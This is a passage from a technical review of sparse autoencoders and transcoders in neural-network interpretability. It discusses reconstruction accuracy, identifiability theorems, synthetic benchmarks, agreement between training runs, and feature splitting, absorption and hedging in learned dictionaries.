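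Other experiments separate the encoder's errors from the dictionary's. Gao and colleagues kept the elements the encoders selected and recalculated only the coefficients, which noticeably reduced the error for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the trained dictionaries but replaced the encoder with an iterative search. With the search limited to ten elements, dictionaries trained with about 100 active elements did better than those trained with about ten. An SAE trained to be very sparse may therefore learn a worse dictionary than it could with a better encoder.

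Bricken and colleagues worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover patterns that the network itself can't access. This was a reason to prefer a weak encoder like an SAE's, which closely resembles an MLP layer and so can detect roughly what the next MLP could detect. If the network reads patterns in one step, matching pursuit's better reconstruction could come partly from elements that play no role in the network's computation. But a deep network might read a pattern over several later layers, and a one-step encoder could then miss patterns that the network uses. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this an important open question.

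### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different training target. It takes the vector **x** that enters an MLP and learns to predict the vector that the MLP outputs. Its reconstruction loss is

‖MLP(**x**) − (D**z** + **b**)‖<sup>2</sup>,

where **z** contains the coefficients that its encoder computes from **x**. An SAE describes the activity at one place in the network, while a transcoder approximates a step of the computation. McDougall and colleagues also train skip transcoders, which add a term W<sub>skip</sub>**x** to the prediction. This term handles the part of the MLP's behaviour that is linear and leaves the rest to the dictionary elements.

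Transcoders make it easier to trace effects between layers. As Shi and colleagues explain, if we hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of element *i* on the reading of element *j* in a later transcoder is

z<sub>i</sub>(**d**<sub>i</sub> · **w**<sub>j</sub>),

where **w**<sub>j</sub> is the row of encoder weights for element *j*. Only z<sub>i</sub> depends on the input. If **d**<sub>i</sub> · **w**<sub>j</sub> is 0.5, a coefficient of 2 for element *i* always adds 1 to the reading of element *j*. With SAEs, the effect has to pass through the MLP's own nonlinearity, so the connection can change from one input to the next. This is an advantage over SAEs rather than over neurons. In a standard MLP, each neuron also reads its input and writes its output with fixed weights.

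It is unclear how much accuracy transcoders sacrifice for this. According to Shi and colleagues, Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs in the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. The first Gemma Scope paper found transcoders strictly worse than SAEs in six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Both groups acknowledge that differences in tuning could explain the results.

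### The size and accuracy of existing dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary had 131,072 elements. In 2024, Anthropic trained one with 34 million elements for its model Claude 3 Sonnet, although Gao and colleagues note that only about 12 million were alive. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, with 16 million elements, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. The first Gemma Scope, also released in 2024, contained more than 400 SAEs covering Gemma 2 models.

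More recent releases cover whole families of models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes JumpReLU SAEs and skip transcoders for every layer. The SAEs have from about 16,000 to a million elements, with target L0 values from 10 to 150. *Qwen-Scope* provides TopK SAEs for the residual stream at every layer of seven Qwen models, with two SAEs per layer and 544 in total. They have between 32,000 and 128,000 elements, or 16 to 64 times the width of the residual stream, and an L0 of 50 or 100. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds SAEs for versions of Qwen3 trained to follow instructions, covering attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream.

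According to Shi and colleagues, the developers of the first Gemma Scope warned that many of its elements probably overlap, and that having 30 million elements wouldn't show that there are 30 million patterns.

A common way to measure reconstruction quality is to replace a layer's activation vectors with the SAE's reconstructions and see how much worse the model predicts text. "Loss recovered" is 100% if predictions are as good as before, and 0% if they are as bad as when the layer's vectors are replaced with zeros. The results below, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, are for standard SAEs with 196,608 elements at one layer of Gemma-7B. The model's normal loss is 2.54.

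| L0 | Loss recovered | Loss with the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4 | 91.9% | 3.93 |
| 21.3 | 95.7% | 3.27 |
| 27.8 | 97.2% | 3.03 |

The percentages overstate how well the SAEs work because the baseline they are measured against, setting the whole residual stream to zero, gives a very high loss (19.6 in this case). Gao and colleagues' 16-million-element SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss in GPT-4, but with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute.

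Researchers also report explained variance, the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the SAE reproduces. Figures from different releases are hard to compare, partly because developers treat unusual tokens differently. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, a similar release for Meta's Llama, leave out tokens that mark the start or end of a text, while Qwen-Scope removes vectors above a length that its developers don't specify.

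The effect of dictionary size is easier to see within a single project. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 SAEs. According to the formula, with 128 active elements, a dictionary of 131,072 elements leaves about 34% of the variance unexplained, one of 16 million leaves about 23%, and no dictionary, however large, leaves less than about 18%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the remainder could be noise or some other kind of structure. If it is structure that the network uses, the premise that the layer holds its patterns as sparse combinations of directions is only partly true.

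## Does sparsity recover the network's own patterns?

The third premise of the argument for dictionaries is that sparse factorisation finds the directions the network uses to represent its patterns. An SAE's ability to rebuild much of a layer's activity doesn't establish this, because many other dictionaries could do the same.

### Why reconstruction cannot choose the axes

Suppose that a dictionary D and coefficients Z approximate the activation matrix A. For any invertible matrix M with one row and one column per element,

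ZD<sup>T</sup> = (ZM)(M<sup>−1</sup>D<sup>T</sup>).

The right-hand side uses different coefficients and elements but gives exactly the same reconstruction. In the three-neuron layer, we could replace the elements for fur and wheels with "fur" and "fur plus wheels". A picture of wheels alone would then have the coefficients −1 and 1, because subtracting fur from the combined element leaves wheels. Explained variance would not change, and neither would the loss of a language model running on the reconstructions. Infinitely many dictionaries give the same reconstructions, so reconstruction accuracy alone can't show which one the network uses.

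### How sparsity breaks the tie

If a dictionary consists of the directions of two patterns, which have length 1 and are at right angles, a picture with one pattern has the coefficients (1, 0) or (0, 1), whose absolute values add up to 1. Rotating both elements by 45 degrees changes the coefficients to (0.71, −0.71) or (0.71, 0.71) and raises the sum to 1.41. For a rotation by θ, the sum is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which equals 1 only at multiples of 90 degrees, where the rotation just swaps the elements or reverses their signs. A penalty on the squares of the coefficients would not favor the original directions, because cos<sup>2</sup>θ + sin<sup>2</sup>θ is 1 at every angle.

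For pictures that contain both patterns, the penalty is lower on the wrong axes. Their coefficients are (1, 1) on the original elements, which add up to 2, but (1.41, 0) on the rotated ones. If every pattern has strength 1, the original elements have the lower total penalty only when fewer than about 41% of the pictures with at least one pattern contain both. Sparsity therefore works best when the patterns often appear separately. If two patterns always appear together, no unsupervised method based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

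### When only one sparse dictionary fits

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that sparsity can leave only one possible dictionary, even when it has more elements than the layer has neurons. They assume that each activation vector is an exact weighted sum of elements from an unknown dictionary of *m* elements, and require three conditions:

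1. Each input uses at most *k* elements.
2. Two different sums of *k* or fewer elements never give the same vector. If the dictionary has at least 2*k* elements, this means that any 2*k* of them are linearly independent.
3. The data include enough inputs for every possible combination of *k* elements, with varied coefficients. In one version of the theorem, *k* + 1 inputs per combination are enough if their coefficients are random.

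Any other dictionary of *m* elements that rebuilds every input exactly, using at most *k* elements each time, must then be the same except for the order, signs and lengths of its elements. In the version with random coefficients, this holds with probability one.

Suppose every picture shown to the three-neuron layer contains two of the three patterns, in varying amounts. All the pictures with fur and wheels lie in one plane through the origin, and all those with fur and lettering lie in another. These two planes meet only along the fur direction. A dictionary of three elements that uses two per picture has to reproduce all three planes, so its elements must lie along the lines where the planes meet. We can therefore find the fur direction even though no picture contains fur alone. The theorem requires three pictures of each pair, or nine in total.

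The second condition limits how many patterns can be active at once. A layer with *p* neurons can have at most *p* linearly independent directions, so 2*k* can't exceed *p* in a dictionary with more elements than neurons. The code with three patterns at 120 degrees in two dimensions meets the condition if each picture contains one pattern, but not if some contain two.

The third condition is having enough data. With 3,200 elements and 20 active at a time, the theorem needs about 10<sup>53</sup> inputs, while the largest SAE for GPT-4 was trained on 40 billion. Much less data may be enough in practice, because the theorem's number is sufficient but not necessary. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that suggests this. Researchers used a random matrix to compress 16 × 16 patches of natural photographs to half as many dimensions, then learned a sparse dictionary for the compressed patches.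 The dictionary's elements looked like noise, but when the researchers correlated the coefficients with the original patches, they found the same kind of oriented edges that sparse coding learns from uncompressed photographs.

### Where real activations may break the conditions

The theorem requires exact reconstruction, but Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 implies that even an unlimited dictionary would leave some variance unexplained. If the unexplained part is small random noise, the theorem's conclusion may still be roughly right, but if it is structure that isn't sparse, the first condition fails.

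Some patterns may not lie along single directions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models place the days of the week around a circle in a plane. Other patterns seem to depend on the length of an activation vector as well as its direction. Klindt and colleagues add that properties such as an object's pose may have a shape that no set of straight axes can match.

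Real data also lack some of the combinations that the theorem requires. A picture of a golden retriever is always a picture of a dog, so no input would contain the golden retriever pattern without the dog pattern. An SAE could then learn a golden retriever element that includes part of the dog direction. Matryoshka SAEs are meant to reduce this kind of fault.

Even if real activations met all three conditions, researchers would not know the right values of *m* and *k*. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the dictionary, and training can stop at a local minimum.

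More recently, Klindt and colleagues have asked why a network would hold its patterns as sums of directions. They build on a theorem that Reizinger and colleagues proved in 2024 for networks trained to classify objects. Under certain assumptions about how the data arise, a network that reaches the lowest possible loss represents the underlying variables up to a linear transformation. Klindt and colleagues argue that sparse coding could then separate those variables. But the theorem assumes that the layer has as many dimensions as there are variables, so it doesn't cover layers with more variables than dimensions, which is the case that motivates overcomplete dictionaries.

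An SAE could fail to find a layer's sparse dictionary even if a unique one exists. According to Klindt and colleagues, O'Neill and colleagues proved in 2025 that an SAE's one-step encoder can't recover sparse coefficients optimally, even when compressed sensing guarantees that they can be recovered. Replacing the encoder with a small multilayer network improved recovery.

### Recovering known directions

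Researchers can check whether an SAE finds the right directions if they generate the activation vectors themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and treated each as a pattern. Each vector was a weighted sum of the patterns present in it, 20 on average. They made one dataset in which every pattern was equally common and another in which the most common pattern was present in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000.

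Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 dictionary elements and a target L0 of 20. These settings gave the SAEs an advantage, since nobody knows the corresponding numbers for a real network. To measure recovery, they found the dictionary element closest to each true direction.

| SAE design | Patterns recovered, equal frequencies | Patterns recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
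|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

Explained variance did not indicate which dictionary was closest to the network's own patterns. With equal frequencies, the three weaker designs still explained about 67% of the variance, even though BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 directions at a cosine similarity above 0.8. With long-tailed frequencies, all four designs explained about 71%, but TopK recovered about five times as many patterns as the others.

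TopK's near-perfect score shows that the activation vectors contained enough information to identify the directions when all patterns were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on active elements made training less likely to find other solutions. They also warn that its advantage may be an artefact of the simple data, because on a real language model, TopK SAEs were no easier to distinguish from SAEs with partly random weights than other designs were.

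In the long-tailed data, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common patterns. This makes sense because SAEs are trained to minimise average error, and learning rare patterns reduces it only a little. The most common 9% of patterns account for about 59% of all pattern occurrences, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. If the frequencies of real patterns are also long-tailed, SAEs could miss most of these patterns, including rare ones that matter a great deal when they occur.

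The test may have been harder than the problem in a real layer. Compressed sensing theory suggests that the number of dimensions needed for recovery is roughly an unspecified constant times *k* ln(*m*/*k*). In this test, *k* ln(*m*/*k*) is about 102, slightly more than the 100 dimensions available. The patterns were independent, though, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder.

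Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with correlated patterns. It has 16,384 patterns in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active, so the same formula gives only about 210. About two thirds of the patterns belong to trees in which a narrow pattern can be active only if a broader one is. They trained SAEs with 4,096 elements, because they expect a real model to have more patterns than any SAE has elements. None of the five SAE designs they tested recovered the patterns perfectly. They argue that a design that fails on this data is very unlikely to work on a real language model, because they built the data as sparse sums of directions.

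Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark. The results below are for 100 active elements. Recovery is the average cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest dictionary element.

| SAE design | Explained variance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 0.84 | 0.38 |

TopK again did best and Matryoshka did worst. But when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five designs on the same benchmark, Matryoshka had the best recovery, despite explaining relatively little variance. The two groups used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK. Their Matryoshka SAEs also did worse when L0 was low, apparently because many elements died. The ranking evidently depends on how researchers train the SAEs,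 so neither study shows which design is best for a real network.

On the benchmark, matching pursuit, a stronger encoder, rebuilt the vectors well but didn't learn the true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that it reduced the error by exploiting small overlaps between patterns. So the better reconstructions Costa and colleagues got with matching pursuit are weak evidence that it found better directions. This doesn't contradict O'Neill and colleagues' result, because an encoder can be good at finding coefficients for the correct dictionary and still help training settle on a wrong one.

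### Agreement between training runs

Nobody knows the true directions in a real network, but researchers can train several SAEs and check whether they learn the same directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each SAE had 32,768 elements and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in their random starting weights, which were set by a number called the seed.

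They paired the elements of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity within pairs, once using the encoder weights and once using the dictionary elements. An element counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of elements were shared. For two SAEs with about 131,000 elements, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

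These figures are far above chance, since two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never have a similarity of 0.7. But they are low if each SAE is supposed to find the network's one true dictionary. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia model and found that about 35% of an SAE's elements had no match in any of the other eight. If each element had an independent 42% chance of a match in each of those eight, only about 1% would be unmatched. So some elements must recur in most runs, while others appear in only one.

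The most frequently active elements tended to recur in all nine SAEs, and the rarest tended to appear in only one. This resembles the bias towards common patterns in the synthetic data. Elements that recurred also had better automated interpretability scores on average, but many unshared elements scored well. One unshared element responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1, although its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Unshared elements are therefore not all noise, and a single SAE probably misses many patterns that people could recognise.

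There are at least two explanations for the disagreement. The first is that the layer may hold many more real patterns than the SAE has elements, so each run finds a different selection of them. We might then expect larger SAEs to agree more, because each would find a larger share of the same patterns, but Paulo and Belrose found that they agreed less. The second is that training stops at different local minima. In support of this, Korznikov and colleagues found that a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 2B explained 80% of the variance after only 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its elements still pointed close to their random starting directions. Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training increased agreement. They conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a definitive list of the network's patterns.

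How much SAEs trained from different seeds disagree depends on their type. Standard and Gated SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of smaller standard SAEs for GPT-2 had found that different seeds shared more than 90% of their elements. SAEs can also be trained to agree. Paulo and Belrose cite work by Marks and colleagues, who improved TopK SAEs by training two at once and pushing them to align. Archetypal SAEs have the same aim.

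But stability doesn't show that a dictionary is correct. PCA gives the same elements on every run over the same data, yet in the earlier example it returned mixtures of fur and wheels. TopK was the least stable design in Paulo and Belrose's comparison but the most accurate in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic tests. Shared starting weights can also inflate the agreement between dictionaries. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope release started from the same seed, which probably helped another group match elements between neighbouring layers.

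Another reply is that comparing single elements is too strict. Suppose a pattern occupies a plane, as the days of the week do. One SAE might cover the plane with three elements 120 degrees apart, and another might use the same arrangement rotated by 60 degrees. Non-negative sums of either set can reach every point in the plane, but the highest similarity between an element of one set and an element of the other is 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's test would count none of them as shared. Comparing whole subspaces would show perfect agreement. Paulo and Belrose acknowledge that different runs might approximate the same nonlinear pattern in different ways.

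This reply defends the idea that SAEs find real structure, but it weakens the case for interpreting dictionary elements one by one. If only the plane is real, the choice of three directions within it is arbitrary, and a label for one of them describes the SAE as much as the network. Korznikov and colleagues similarly object to the idea that elements represent patterns only in groups, because researchers normally label and edit single elements.

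### The geometry each design assumes

Differences between SAEs can also come from their encoders. Hindupur and colleagues argue that each SAE design can isolate only patterns whose arrangement suits its encoder. An element of a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can respond to one pattern alone only if a flat boundary separates that pattern from all the others.

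Suppose a layer represents short, medium and long fur by vectors of length 1, 2 and 3 in the same direction. A flat boundary can separate short or long fur from the other two, but it can't separate medium fur from both short and long. Hindupur and colleagues tested whether SAEs have this limit, using clusters of points in two dimensions, where each cluster stood for a pattern. They used the F1 score to measure how well single elements detected each cluster. The score is 1 if an element is active for every point in the cluster and for no others. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the rest, but no more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't.

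The region of a TopK element also depends on the readings of the other elements, which makes its shape more flexible. But TopK uses a fixed number of active elements, which doesn't suit patterns that differ in complexity. Hindupur and colleagues tested this with five clusters that occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs could use more elements for the more complex clusters.

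Costa and colleagues identify another built-in bias in SAEs with one-step encoders, which tend to learn elements that are nearly at right angles to each other and so can miss patterns whose directions overlap strongly. Matching pursuit can in theory handle strong overlaps, as long as they are confined to small groups of elements.

To show that a different design can find different patterns, Hindupur and colleagues built SpaDE. It compares the activation vector **a** with a learned point **w**<sub>j</sub> for each element and computes

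**z** = Sparsemax(−λ**s**), where s<sub>j</sub> = ‖**a** − **w**<sub>j</sub>‖<sup>2</sup>.

Sparsemax subtracts the same number from every reading and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the number so that the coefficients add up to 1. Only elements whose points are close to the activation vector remain active, and how many remain active can vary. For the readings −1, −1.4 and −3, for example, sparsemax subtracts −1.7 and gives the coefficients 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

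SpaDE's best elements scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the two-dimensional test. Hindupur and colleagues also trained SAEs with 200 elements on DINOv2, a vision model, using photographs from ten classes. SpaDE's best elements matched the classes more closely than the other designs' best elements did, and matched a few classes perfectly. This supports the claim that the choice of SAE affects which patterns researchers find, even in a real network. It also weakens the case for treating any one dictionary as the network's own, because choosing the right design requires some knowledge of how the network arranges its patterns.

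However, all the patterns in these tests are mutually exclusive, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge, which favors a method like SpaDE that assigns each input to nearby points. A photograph of a dog beside a car contains two patterns. Because SpaDE's coefficients must add up to 1, it can't give both patterns a coefficient of 1, whereas a sum of directions can. SpaDE may also split one pattern into several special cases if training makes it too sparse. Hindupur and colleagues present it as an example of how to match a design to the data, not as the best SAE for every purpose.

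## Does one dictionary element stand for one pattern?

The fourth premise is that each dictionary element stands for a single pattern and that people can recognise that pattern. This could be true of any one dictionary even if several fit a layer equally well. But people can seem to recognise an element's pattern when the element doesn't stand for a single one. The inputs that activate it most strongly may share an obvious property, even though many other inputs with that property don't activate it.

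### Specificity and sensitivity

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs, because researchers interpret elements through the inputs that activate them. We can then compare the inputs that have a pattern with those that activate an element. An element is specific if it is active only when the pattern is present, and sensitive if it is active whenever the pattern is present. Researchers usually measure specificity by precision, the share of the element's activations in which the pattern is present, and sensitivity by recall, the share of the pattern's occurrences that activate the element. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

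Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 tokens start with S.

| Element | Active, starts with S | Active, other letter | Silent, starts with S | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0 | 700 | 100% | 30% | 0.46 |
| B | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 25% | 100% | 0.40 |
| C | 800 | 200 | 200 | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |

Element A is perfectly specific but not sensitive, and element B is the reverse. The inputs that activate element A are all tokens that start with S, so a researcher who looked only at those inputs could not notice the 700 such tokens it misses. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that most earlier work relied on maximally activating examples, and that more rigorous studies often measured only precision.

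Chanin and colleagues measured both on a task with clear right answers, naming the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled activation vectors, on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. They then found the element in each Gemma Scope SAE whose encoder weights best matched the probe. No SAE's elements identified first letters as well as the probes did. Elements from SAEs with a low L0 tended to be specific but miss many cases, while elements from SAEs with a high L0 tended to be sensitive but give many false alarms. The probes were trained with labels and the SAEs were not, but the probes' success shows that the activation vectors contained the information.

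### Feature splitting

In a larger dictionary, several narrower elements often replace a broad one, which is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Bricken and colleagues' language model. A smaller dictionary had one element that was active on base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three: one for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text.

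Each of the three can be specific, but none is sensitive to base64 as a whole. Splitting a pattern across several elements isn't necessarily a problem. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one element for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". They point out that both are easy to identify, and that a researcher might prefer either the pair or a single element depending on the question.

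But splitting doesn't show that the network makes the finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues generated data from two clusters in 100 dimensions, with no finer structure. For a wide range of sparsity penalty weights, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed elements had a lower loss (reconstruction error plus the penalty) than the best dictionary of two elements. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found a property with only two possible values that was split among at least ten elements. Each element was active on a small group of prompts with no obvious theme.

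### Absorption

When a pattern is split, several elements cover it, and a researcher can look for them. Absorption occurs when an element seems to represent a whole pattern but misses some cases of it. This happens when a narrower pattern always appears with a broader one, as the word "short" always appears with the pattern "starts with S".

Let **s** be the direction for "starts with S" and **t** the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. If we ignore everything else about the words, the activation vector is **s** for "sun" and **s** + **t** for "short". In this example, the sparsity penalty favours absorption.

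1. With one element along **s** and one along **t**, "sun" needs one coefficient of 1 and "short" needs two. The penalty for "short" is 2.
2. Suppose we replace the element along **t** with one along **s** + **t**, scaled to length 1. This element can rebuild "short" by itself, with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41.
3. The S element now has to be silent on "short", or the reconstruction would contain **s** twice. If its encoder weights are **s** − **t**, its reading is 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short".
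4. Both words are still rebuilt perfectly, but the penalty for "short" has fallen from 2 to 1.41 and the number of active elements from two to one.

The S element now responds to words that start with S, except *short*, and the element for *short* also contains the S direction. Shi and colleagues show that gradually moving from the original solution to the absorbing one lowers the penalty throughout, without changing the reconstruction. This explains how training can reach the absorbing solution, but it doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary always has absorption.

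Chanin and colleagues tested the explanation on artificial data with four patterns at right angles. When the patterns were independent, an SAE with four elements recovered them perfectly. When one pattern could occur only with another, the element for the broader pattern did not activate whenever the narrower pattern was present. The SAE still recovered the other two patterns perfectly.

They found the same thing in a real network. One Gemma Scope SAE has an element that identifies tokens starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but is inactive on "short". A different element is active on "short" and its variants. It points about a fifth as strongly in the probe's S direction as the main S element does, but its coefficient on "short" is about five times as large, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

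To check that the network used this contribution, they set the element to zero. The model's score for the letter S fell by more than 6 relative to the average of the other letters. No other element had an effect as large as 0.5. When they removed the S direction from the element before repeating the test, the large effect disappeared. This is strong evidence of absorption for one word in one SAE.

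Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the main elements don't activate at all and one other element has by far the largest effect. The count covers only spelling, and the method doesn't work in Gemma's later layers, where the model has already moved the letter information to another token.

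Absorption matters most when researchers use an element as a detector. If an element that seems to represent deception is inactive, deception may still be present, because a more specific element might have activated instead.

### Hedging

In absorption, the dictionary has elements for both the broad and the narrow pattern. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes what happens when the dictionary has room for only one. Suppose 30% of pictures show dogs other than golden retrievers, 10% show golden retrievers, and the rest show no dogs. The "dog" and "golden retriever" directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and a golden retriever's activation vector is the sum of the two. The SAE has one element, and it uses the same direction to detect a pattern and to rebuild the activation vector.

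If the element points exactly along the dog direction, it rebuilds dogs other than golden retrievers perfectly but leaves out the golden retriever direction entirely. Tilting it towards that direction adds a small error for other dogs but removes a larger one for golden retrievers. The best angle is about 17 degrees, which makes the element equal to "dog" plus about 0.3 of "golden retriever".

| Picture | Share of pictures | Squared error, pure dog element | Squared error, tilted element |
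|---|---|---|---|
| Other dog | 30% | 0 | 0.08 |
| Golden retriever | 10% | 1 | 0.45 |
| Average over all pictures | | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Chanin and colleagues call this hedging. The reconstruction error causes it, whereas the sparsity penalty causes absorption. A stronger penalty doesn't prevent hedging here, because the tilted element is active on exactly the same pictures as the pure one.

Hedging can occur even when neither pattern includes the other. When two patterns occur together less often than chance predicts, the element for one picks up a negative amount of the other. When they occur together more often than chance predicts but can also occur separately, it picks up a positive amount, although a strong enough penalty can remove this if the correlation is weak.

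To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 elements to trained SAEs and continued training them, along with copies that had no added elements. If an old element had been hedging, it should lose some of the direction that a new element now represents. The old elements changed more along the new elements' directions than along random ones. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 elements or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

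A single element added in one case came to represent style sheets in web pages. The existing element that lost the most of the new element's direction was active on "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use when linking to style sheets. This fits the explanation, but one example from web-page code can't show how common hedging is among ordinary concepts.

### Whether there is a right dictionary size

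Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption. Shi and colleagues report that in SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, increasing the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 elements improved reconstruction for every design but worsened absorption for all except Matryoshka.

Researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's "true" patterns. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (made of units that can't be divided into smaller parts). The differences between SAEs trained from different seeds already count against uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested the other two properties.

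To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 elements, and inserted elements from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If an inserted element reduced the reconstruction error, it added information the smaller SAE lacked. If it increased the error, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the insertion duplicated it. Elements with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every element in the smaller SAE usually reduced the error.

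Of the 1,536 elements in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest match there had a similarity of only about 0.3. Small dictionaries therefore leave out some patterns entirely, as well as representing others too coarsely.

Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionary elements are atomic by training a second SAE on the elements of the first. This "meta-SAE" rebuilds each element from a smaller dictionary of meta-elements. It used 2,304 meta-elements to rebuild 49,152 elements, with about four active for each. An element for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-elements for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

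To check whether such breakdowns made sense, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of an element's meta-elements and asked it to choose the matching element from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-elements also closely resembled the elements of ordinary SAEs of a similar size.

Optimising for sparsity favours such combinations, just as it favours an element for "fur and wheels together". With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with one element for each of the nine combinations is sparser than one with six elements for the separate colours and shapes, because each coloured shape activates one element instead of two. But the nine-element dictionary makes it harder to see that all blue shapes have something in common.

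However, an element can have parts without mixing unrelated patterns. An element that is active only for Einstein still has one clear subject, so this result counts against atomicity more than against monosemanticity. The breakdowns are also rough, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the elements.

Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits their task. A narrow dictionary might be enough to find text about chemistry, while distinguishing individual chemical elements might require a wider one. This is reasonable advice for using a tool, but it means that the number of patterns a researcher finds partly depends on a size chosen before training. The number of active dictionary elements (L0) is a similar choice. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that dictionary elements mix correlated patterns when L0 is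 too low and become hard to interpret for other reasons when it is too high.

### Patterns that need several directions

Some patterns may not fit a single element in a dictionary of any size. For example, language models place the days of the week around a circle, and Engels and colleagues found similar circles for months and years. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. An element pointing at Monday then gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative values for the other four days.

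A JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 0.7 could therefore have seven elements, each active for exactly one day. Every element would be perfectly specific and sensitive, but a researcher couldn't tell from a list of seven separate elements that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. The three elements described earlier, 120 degrees apart, would each be active for several days. A researcher has to look at the elements together to see the circle.

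Shi and colleagues point out that a circle in a plane is consistent with a linear account of representation if a pattern can occupy a plane instead of a line. Curved sets of activation vectors, often called manifolds, are harder to describe. As an example, they cite a 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues on a language model that counts characters. The model represents the count as a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions.

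Straight directions can approximate a curve if there are enough of them, each covering a short stretch. A larger dictionary can keep dividing the curve into shorter stretches, so splitting has no natural end. Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B in 2026. According to Shi and colleagues, the SAEs needed far more elements to capture a manifold than the number of dimensions it occupies.

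These findings count against single neurons as well. A neuron is also one direction, so its activation can't specify a position on a circle. Even if the plane for the days lined up exactly with two neurons, each neuron would respond to several days, and a researcher would have to read both to identify the day.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs are meant to reduce absorption, because their inner dictionaries have to rebuild each activation vector without using more specific elements. But Chanin and colleagues point out that each inner dictionary is a narrow SAE and therefore prone to hedging.

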